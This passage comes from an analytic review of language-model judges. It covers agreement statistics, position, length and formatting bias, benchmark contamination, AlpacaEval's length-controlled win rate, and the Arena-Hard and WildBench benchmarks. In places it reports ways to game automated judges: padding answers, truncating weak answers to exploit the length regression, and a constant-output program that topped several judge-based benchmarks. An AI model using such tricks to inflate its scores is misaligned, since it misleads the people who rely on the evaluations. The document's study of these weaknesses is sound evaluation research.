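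The rest of the gap comes from ties, which the raw figures leave out and the kappas appear to include. With ties counted, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. About 20 of the 37 points between the raw agreement of 85% and the kappa of 0.48 therefore come from ties, and 17 come from the correction for chance.

The JudgeBench results also suggest that ties lowered kappa but not raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so a tie is always a mistake. Gemini declaring a tie on about 5% of pairs and Claude on about 2% would produce these figures if ties were counted as errors only in the kappas.

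Kappa can also mislead. If a program always shows a judge the chosen answer first in the RewardBench pairs, the correct verdict is always A. Every judge then gets a kappa of 0, however good it is, because its agreement with the labels equals the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the answers, as RewardBench's own program for language-model judges does. Their advice to report kappa is sound, but the 34 to 41 points don't measure agreement by chance.

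### Repeatability and position bias

Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, the repeatability of the verdicts (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.888 to 0.992. Haldar and Hockenmaier found much less stable verdicts, but they had left the models' usual sampling randomness on.

The team also reversed the order of the answers to measure position bias. The score is 0 when neither position has an advantage, and it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest score and was also the most repeatable judge. Reversing the order changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash combined a repeatability of 0.988 with a position bias of 0.125. The paper calls this a paradox, but a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable,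 because repeating a judgment reveals random error and not a fixed bias.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern in two small models that run on a local computer. Each graded 300 answers from a very weak model three times, on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average marks of nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA's marks were 23 points too high on average. The nine people's marks had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is remarkably high for ratings of this kind and worth confirming with other raters.

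The order of the answers tends to affect a judge's verdict more when the judge can't tell which answer is right. The average share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. It fell for the two best judges on JudgeBench, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These changes also explain why the same judge can have very different scores on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini had 67.6% raw agreement in Norman and colleagues' audit but scored 50.0% in Tan and colleagues' study. It changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order changed. Each of those verdicts was right in one order and wrong in the other, so a test with a single order counts about half of those pairs as correct. Subtracting that half, 19 points, from 67.6% leaves 48.6%, close to the result under Tan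 and colleagues' stricter rule.

*Judging the Judges* reported a more favourable result, with a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, it measured the bias by giving each judge two identical answers, and a judge that detects this will declare a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) ran a similar check on a Qwen3.5 model with 485 items from RewardBench 2, and its statistics correspond to no failures. Testing with identical answers is a useful minimum check, but position bias mainly affects different answers of similar quality.

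### Length and formatting

Norman and colleagues report a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical problem since 2023. *Judging the Judges* tested five of the same models and found large effects in three.

Its test used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The test assumed that an unbiased judge would declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often, with scores of −0.04 and −0.12.

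The two sets of scores are on different scales, and both tests have weaknesses. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and an expanded answer may add something useful, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. Norman and colleagues based their measure on differences in length between ordinary MT-Bench answers, where longer answers are often better as well. Their measure also gives nearly the same result for judges that differ greatly in ability and, according to *Judging the Judges*, in how strongly they favor longer answers, so it is probably too insensitive to detect the bias. The near-zero result applies at most to one prompt, with reasoning mostly turned off, on answers written by models from early 2023. Norman and colleagues warn against applying it to other prompts or tasks.

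Formatting had a larger effect than length in *Judging the Judges*. The judges compared plain prose with the same content laid out with headings, lists and bold type. On the same kind of scale, the preference for the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

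### Prompts and grading scales

*Judging the Judges* also compared nine ways of reducing bias. In the most successful, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria before giving a verdict, then repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as ties. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this method raised agreement with human raters by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

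With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is safer to call the two agreement rates equal, although the paper presents the result as a cheap model beating an expensive one. Some of the method's improvement may come from declaring more ties, because the human raters declared many.

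In single-answer grading, the choice of scale can affect how closely models agree with humans. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models grade 150 items from six benchmarks, including MT-Bench, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10. Even so, the average human and model grades agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

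The models' own grades were also less consistent across scales on MT-Bench and on a benchmark of summaries than on tasks with clearer answers. Scores from two judged benchmarks with different scales may therefore not be comparable, even after conversion to percentages. The evidence for a single best scale is weaker, because there were only 25 items from each benchmark and Li and colleagues note that the best choice can vary with the task. They also measured agreement on the grades themselves, so a judge that gives every answer one point too many would do badly on their measure but still rank the models correctly.

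### Whether the judges had seen the tests

MT-Bench was published in 2023, RewardBench in March 2024 and JudgeBench in October 2024, and 18 of the 21 judges came out after all three. The three older judges have kappas of 0.271, 0.309 and 0.325 on JudgeBench, all among the lowest five. Newer judges could score higher because they were trained on the labels, or because models have improved in general. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, reached only 0.372, so a judge released after JudgeBench did not necessarily score high on it.

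Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found direct evidence that RewardBench's prompts have spread into training data. They looked for long runs of words that RewardBench prompts share with popular datasets for training reward models, and found matches for 800 prompts in one dataset, 381 in another and 673 in their own. Many of the matches in their own dataset came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated, and the RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained this model on the benchmark's prompts.

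When Liu and colleagues removed most of the overlap and retrained their two reward models, the scores rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points. The overlapping prompts came with new answers, ranked by a different reward model, so they didn't reveal RewardBench's labels, which would help a judge much more than the prompts alone.

The mathematics section is more suspect. Its pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues think this is why the best reward model scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and programming pairs, while the best on JudgeBench reached only 64%. JudgeBench is also harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove them right. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them for training. This could happen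 if developers had tuned their models to the benchmark, even without leaked data.

None of this shows that the 21 judges trained on the labels. JudgeBench has a further weakness because its questions come from public benchmarks. A judge that has memorised an MMLU-Pro answer can pick the correct response without following the argument in either response. Some developers screen their training data for such questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia's models, describes a check in which a language model decides whether a training example would give an unfair advantage on a benchmark question. The list of benchmarks includes MMLU-Pro but not MT-Bench, JudgeBench or RewardBench.

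RewardBench 2 uses new prompts, and Malik and colleagues made sure that it didn't overlap with 20 common benchmarks, but its own prompts and labels can now enter training data too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general problem with fixed test sets, and its remedies include keeping labels hidden and regularly renewing the questions. JudgeBench's method would suit renewal well because it can turn any new set of questions with an answer key into pairs.

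### The proposed validation procedure

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
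5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

The steps take little effort and would catch several of the problems found in the audit. But the last step's limit on position bias is ambiguous, and the audit's most biased judge would pass under the procedure's definition as written. The procedure defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the first answer's share of wins. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so only changed verdicts can move that share. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. Unless it declared many ties, its bias under this definition can be at most about 0.095, half the published 0.192. The published scores seem to be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins.

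The limit also applies only to highly repeatable judges, although position bias is just as harmful in less repeatable ones. The first step has no minimum for kappa and does not cover ties, even though they account for more than half of the gap it is meant to correct.

The procedure doesn't test for length or formatting bias, because Norman and colleagues consider length a minor concern. It doesn't require margins of error, which the audit also omits, or a contamination check. It also doesn't test whether a judge ranks models correctly, so a judge could pass every step and still favour one developer's models, as GPT-6 Luna did in Han and Kim's study.

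All five steps can also be completed with public benchmarks alone. A company would then learn how the judge handles competition mathematics and chatbot answers from 2023, but not whether it agrees with the company's own experts on answers about its products. To find that out, the company needs human labels on its own material.

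## AlpacaEval and the correction for answer length

Researchers at Stanford University released AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, in 2023. According to its documentation, a full test takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. The same group had paid crowd-workers $242 to evaluate one model on the same number of instructions. In 2024, AlpacaEval's developers changed how they calculated its scores because of length bias, which Norman and colleagues treated as a minor concern in 2026.

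### Instructions, baseline and judge

The benchmark has 805 instructions, which the group first compiled for a project on training models with human feedback. According to *AlpacaFarm* (2023), they wanted requests like those visitors had typed into a public demo of their chat model Alpaca, but couldn't publish the visitors' own words for privacy reasons, so they combined five public test sets, taking between 80 and 252 instructions from each. To check the mixture, they compared the win rates of 11 systems on it with their win rates on 200 of the private requests, and the two matched closely (r² = 0.97). Most of the instructions are simple, such as a question about the causes of the Great Depression or a request for help with neater handwriting.

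The first version of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. GPT-4's answers won 95.3% of comparisons with that baseline, which left little room for better models to score higher. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced both the judge and the baseline with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge receives the two answers in random order and picks the better one. The score for each instruction is the probability the judge assigns to picking the tested model's answer, so a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a win. The win rate is the average score over the 805 instructions, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

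### Why the makers first left length uncorrected

AlpacaEval's makers knew from the start that their judge favoured longer answers. They had collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. When one answer was noticeably longer, people preferred it 64% of the time and GPT-4 68% of the time. A correction would have removed a preference that people seemed to share, so the makers only worded the judge's prompt to weaken the preference and advised against judges that chose the longer answer more than 70% of the time.

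A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters in 62.2% of cases, almost as often as one rater agreed with the majority of the other three (65.7%). GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 69.2%. But the rule's ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's ranking.

AlpacaEval's makers suspected that their human raters' preference for longer answers came from how they had collected the verdicts, not from a true human bias. However, human raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, also leaned towards longer answers, slightly more than model judges did.

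The human verdicts were a poor guide to what happened next, for two reasons. First, they covered only short answers, because the models in the earlier project could write at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 225 words. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 tokens. Second, nobody had written those answers to win on a leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out that length can predict human preference well until developers start to optimise for the score. A developer who pads every answer then gains from the judge's preference for length, even if readers dislike the padding.

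Developers can also optimise for length without meaning to. Many train their models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the preferred answer tends to be longer. The model then learns to write more. In an experiment in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), a small Mistral model's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds of such training.

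By March 2024, the effect was visible on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. One entry used a small open model from Mistral to write 16 answers to each instruction and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters and had a win rate of 34.9%. Answers from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, averaged 1,388 characters and had a win rate of 29.0%.

Dubois and colleagues measured how far a developer could move the score just by changing the prompt. The GPT-4 Turbo preview scored 22.9% against its own normal answers when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

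### The regression

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors:

probability that the judge prefers the model = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a positive sum gives more. The terms are:

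- **Model term:** how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, apart from length.
- **Length term:** φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before.
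- **Instruction term:** an adjustment for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, since a model may do relatively better on, say, programming than on poetry.

The corrected win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose the model term is −0.4 and the instruction term is 0. The model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.9, so the length term is 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.69. The terms add up to 0.29, which gives a raw win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.29)), or 57%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%. The model appears to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would lose at equal length. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the length term would be 0.87 and the raw win rate 62%, but the corrected rate would still be 40%.

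Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, from all models together. They then fitted the other values separately for each model, so that adding a model would not change the existing scores. Under this formula, as with a plain win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 40% against B, then B scores 60% against A.

The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could truncate the answers on which the model does badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which barely affected ordinary models and reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

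### Effect on the scores

The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the prompt. The table gives win rates in percent for three versions of the prompt.

| Win rate and prompt | GPT-4 Turbo preview | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise | 22.9 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| Raw, normal | 50.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Raw, detailed | 64.3 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
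| Corrected, concise | 41.9 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| Corrected, normal | 50.0 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| Corrected, detailed | 51.6 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 23.2 |

The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrinks from 41 points to 10, and the effect for Mixtral almost disappears. Claude 2.1 can still gain 5 points when told to give more detail, which is enough to match the normal version of GPT-4.

The correction raised Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4% on the leaderboard and lowered the Mistral system with 16 attempts from 34.9% to 30.0%. Commercial models generally gained, because they tended to write shorter answers. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with such models having exploited the length bias, though it doesn't show whether their developers intended that.

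The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's. On 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by about two instead of four. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not conclusive, since a bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 38 models also varied widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to get.

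The increase in correlation still suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did. The voters could see how long the answers were, and these ratings did not yet include style control. If the judge and the voters had favored length equally, removing its effect from the judge's scores should have lowered the correlation.

Correcting for length does not protect a benchmark against deliberate cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) got top scores on several benchmarks with a language model as judge, including AlpacaEval 2.0, using a program whose output did not depend on the question. In October 2024, the best corrected score that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified was 57.5%, while the best community submission had 78.5%.

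### Length as a sign of quality

A correction for length may remove credit that a longer answer deserves for its content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Repeating an answer three times or padding it with broad, unrelated details brought its win rate below 50%, so the judge did not reward length as such. It preferred detailed answers to normal ones and normal ones to concise ones, as people did.

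Hu and colleagues had people compare three kinds of answers with AlpacaEval's baseline answers. One kind came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People's win rate | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are within about 5 points of the human win rates, while the length-corrected rates differ from them by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the corrected win rate has inherent problems.

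Dubois and colleagues had already partly answered this objection by describing the correction in causal terms. A model affects the judge's preference directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. The raw win rate measures both effects, while the corrected one is meant to measure only the direct effect. People comparing a concise answer with a long one also respond to both quality and length, so their verdicts should differ from the corrected score even if the correction works perfectly.

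The raw win rate is the better guide to which of two given answers people will prefer. The length-corrected win rate is probably better for ranking models, because a user can get a longer or shorter answer by asking for it, so a model's usual answer length is weak evidence of its ability.

The regression may still fail to isolate the direct effect. All three kinds of answers in the table come from the same model as the baseline, so one might expect corrected win rates near 50%. The rate for the detailed answers is close to that, but the rate for the concise ones isn't. A model may also write more on subjects it knows well, so its longer answers win partly because they are more accurate. The regression would count some of that advantage as an effect of length and correct too much.

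Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo write baseline answers in five length ranges, up to 1,000 words, and compared each model's answer with a baseline answer from the same range. In a repeat of the human test, the judge's win rates were within about 1 point of people's. That is a good result, but the test covered only three kinds of answers from one model. The quality of the baseline answers may also vary with their target length.

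They used the same method to measure how much of the gain from preference training is due to length. Training raised the AlpacaEval win rates of three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and lengthened the answers by about 40%. With baseline answers of matching length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Matching the length therefore removed between about a sixth and a third of the improvement.

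### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, mostly to compare methods of preference training on small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the corrected win rate as its main measure. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both the raw and corrected win rates, with the standard judge and baseline. Most researchers can no longer use that judge, because OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 Turbo preview on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The stored baseline answers remain usable, but new models need a different judge. OpenAI will also shut down three common substitutes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027.

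Many recent papers have changed more than the judge. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) went back to text-davinci-003 as the baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compared each trained model with its own untrained version. It reported only raw win rates and relied on an instruction to the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. *MixDPO* (2026) kept a GPT-4 Turbo judge but used other prompts and its own baseline. It cites the high correlation between AlpacaEval and human judgements, although that result came from the standard prompts and baseline. Scores from these set-ups can't be compared with each other or with the old leaderboard.

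Researchers have also used the regression outside AlpacaEval. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted it for personalised answers, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) adapted it for translations. In the translation study, it changed the win rates by only 1 to 2 points, probably because two translations of the same text seldom differ much in length.

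Tsai and colleagues' experiment shows how hard modified versions can be to interpret. They used GPT-4o to supply model answers and rate candidates when training Llama 3.1 8B, then used it as both judge and baseline in the evaluation. After three rounds of training, the corrected win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, above Llama 3.1 70B's 41.4%. Tsai and colleagues caution that their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard and that nobody has shown the 0.98 correlation for their set-up. They also found 13 of the 805 instructions word for word in their training data, too few to explain the gain.

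In separate runs, Tsai and colleagues tested whether the model answers from GPT-4o had helped. Leaving them out halved the average length, from 5,324 to 2,648 characters. The raw win rate hardly changed, from 41.8% to 40.9%, but the corrected one fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. The GPT-4o answers therefore made a clear difference only to the corrected score. The correction even raised the score of the version with the longer answers, presumably because the judge rejected some of the longest ones and the regression attributed those losses to length. They had not checked whether the regression works for answers this long.

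## Arena-Hard and benchmarks built from users' prompts

The team behind Chatbot Arena could draw on the prompts that visitors type into the site every day, some of them hard, while AlpacaEval's makers worked with older test sets. In April 2024 the team released Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 of these prompts on which a language model judges the answers, along with the software that selected them. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) call the software BenchBuilder and present it as a way to renew a benchmark continually without anyone choosing the questions by hand.

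### From 200,000 prompts to 500

BenchBuilder started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. An embedding model then turned each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts on similar subjects. A clustering algorithm used these lists to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

Next, a language model gave every prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. "Write something about trees" might get a single point for creativity, while a request to find out why a program runs out of memory on large files might get five or six. Each topic's score was the average of its prompts' scores. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and a topic the software had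 labelled "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. According to Arena, the benchmark consists of two random prompts from each of 250 topics that scored at least 6.

The team tested whether the scores pick out useful prompts. It sampled 50 prompts at each score, had GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer them, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate rose with the prompts' score, so the judge's verdicts showed a larger gap between the stronger and weaker model on high-scoring prompts. But the verdicts, like the scores, came from a language model, and experts might not agree with them. Arena also warned that selection by language models could bias the set.

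Selecting two prompts per topic also gives a rare topic as much weight as a common one, and the seven qualities favour technical requests. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 57% of the tasks in Arena-Hard are coding and debugging, compared with 6% coding tasks in AlpacaEval. A high score therefore mostly reflects how a model handles difficult technical requests, which are a small part of what people ask chatbots.

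### From verdicts to a score

Arena-Hard compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt and then chooses one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. It judges every pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model. Zheng and colleagues treated conflicting verdicts as ties, but Arena-Hard counts both verdicts.

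In the benchmark's second version, a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one and a tie as half a win (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*). Suppose a model is much better in 200 verdicts, slightly better in 300, equal in 100, slightly worse in 300 and much worse in 100. It has 900 weighted wins, 600 weighted losses and 100 ties, so its score is 950/1,600, or 59.4%. If strong and slight preferences counted equally, the score would be 55%.

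The benchmark's program then fits a Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does, and converts the ratings back into expected win rates against the baseline. Because each language model is compared only with the baseline, the best-fitting ratings reproduce the weighted win rates. The fit affects the results only when the formula includes other variables, such as answer length.

The program estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It draws at random from the recorded verdicts, some of them more than once, and recalculates all the scores. After 100 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its confidence interval. The interval reflects chance variation in which prompts are in the set, but does not account for consistent bias in the judge.

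### Separability and agreement with confidence

The team wanted a benchmark that could tell similar models apart, and defined separability as the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. It compared benchmarks on 20 leading models, which form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 pairs (87.4%) and MT-Bench separated 43 (22.6%). That is almost four times as many, although the version published in 2025 reports three times.

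This definition of separability is fairly strict. If two scores each have a margin of 2 points, they must be more than 4 points apart to count as separated, while an ordinary significance test would require a gap of about 2.8. But a benchmark can have high separability and still be useless. For example, one that scored answers by word count would separate nearly every pair of models.

Agreement with confidence, the stricter measure on which MT-Bench did badly in Arena's April 2024 test, is a benchmark's net points divided by the number of model pairs that the reference ranking separates. The reference ranking in that test came from Chatbot Arena's English votes. Arena-Hard scored 89.1%. Arena's text gave 22.6% for MT-Bench, but that is also MT-Bench's separability, and the results table of Li and colleagues lists its agreement as 26.6%.

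Arena also tested how well each benchmark's scores predict the ranking from votes. The scores and their margins of error give a probability that model A ranks above model B, which can be checked against the votes. The Brier score penalizes each forecast by the squared error of its probability. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast always gets 0.25. MT-Bench's forecasts were underconfident, and Arena-Hard had a much lower average penalty.

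Length-controlled AlpacaEval also has a lower Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena on these 20 models, about 0.92 compared with 0.98 on the 38 models its developers used. But the correlations imply that a model's places in the AlpacaEval and Arena rankings typically differed by almost the same amount in both sets, about 2.2 among the 38 models and 2.3 among the 20. A difference of two places lowers the correlation more in a shorter list, so correlations from different sets of models are a poor basis for comparing benchmarks.

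### Style control and the figure of 98.6%

Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024, and Arena-Hard adopted it soon after. It adds the style of the answers to the rating formula:

probability that A beats B = logistic(rating of A − rating of B + style terms)

Each style term is the difference between the two answers in one feature, multiplied by a weight. The features are answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The program estimates the weights together with the ratings, then reports the ratings without the style terms. AlpacaEval's length correction works on the same principle, but it estimates a separate length effect for each model and ignores formatting.

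LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the benchmark's code page, lists scores from November 2024 with and without the adjustment. Some of them are in the table.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 869 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
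| Llama 3.1 405B | 658 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 628 | 55.7 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |

When the scores are adjusted for style, OpenAI's o1-mini falls from first place to fourth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from third to first. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores clearly below the baseline before the adjustment and about equal to it afterward. Nemotron is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Nvidia trained further on preferences. Its lead over the original shrinks from 29 points to 19, so style accounts for roughly a third of the apparent gain. As with AlpacaEval, the adjustment may overcorrect.

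The best-known claim about Arena-Hard is that its ranking has a 98.6% correlation with human preferences. This figure comes from the most favourable comparison in the Arena-Hard paper. Both rankings have style control, and the human ranking uses only votes on difficult English prompts, a category that LMSYS presented in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a month after Arena-Hard's release.

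Without style control, the correlation with the ranking from all English votes is 93.2% on the 20 models. Another comparison in the paper, also without style control, gives 96.7%. That comparison also reports 98.6% agreement with confidence, which is easy to mistake for the correlation. Any of these figures would be good for a test that costs about $20 per model. But a developer who runs the benchmark without style control to predict a model's place in the overall English ranking should expect a correlation closer to 93%.

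Style control, like AlpacaEval's length correction, could raise the correlation by removing a preference that is stronger in the judge than in the voters. Restricting the votes to hard prompts would also help, because voters and judge would then rank the models on similar tasks. The 98.6% comes from both changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

### How the judge changes the ranking

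Li and colleagues also had other models judge the same answers. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Across the 20 models ranked, a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by about two with GPT-4 Turbo and by more than four with Llama. Only the judge changed, while the prompts, answers and scoring stayed the same, so a correlation reported for Arena-Hard applies to the particular judge used.

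Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the correlation to 0.965, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.5 places in rank. Using two judges can help if their errors differ, because a bias in one then gets only half the weight. If both favour long answers, the combination will too. With 20 models, the rise from 0.932 could also be partly luck, but Llama's shortfall is too large for luck to explain.

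Arena looked more closely at how GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed as judges. Claude rarely rated one answer much better than the other. It sometimes missed small errors in code or mathematics, and it tended to treat those it found as minor, even when they made the final result wrong. On some programming questions, Claude might favor the simple answer that would teach a user most, while GPT-4 Turbo might favor the most practical one.

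The two judges' verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-step scale in 80% of cases, which Arena called soft agreement, but two judges picking verdicts at random would reach 52%. Claude was also easier to sway. When the team told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its win rate against the GPT-4 baseline rose above 40% with Claude as the judge. The instruction had less effect on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. Telling GPT-3.5 to be "chatty" also lengthened its answers but barely changed its win rate with either judge, so neither was rewarding length alone.

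### WildBench and its checklists

Lin and colleagues also built WildBench from users' prompts, but tried to keep the mix of tasks close to what people ask. They started with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and a chatbot. They kept English conversations of at most five turns, removed toxic and near-identical ones, and used only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the team removed those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, keeping the original proportions of task categories, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

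The average user query in these tasks has 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval, and many tasks include earlier turns of the conversation. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the effects of the G20 summit, with plenty of data and references to ancient Indian history.

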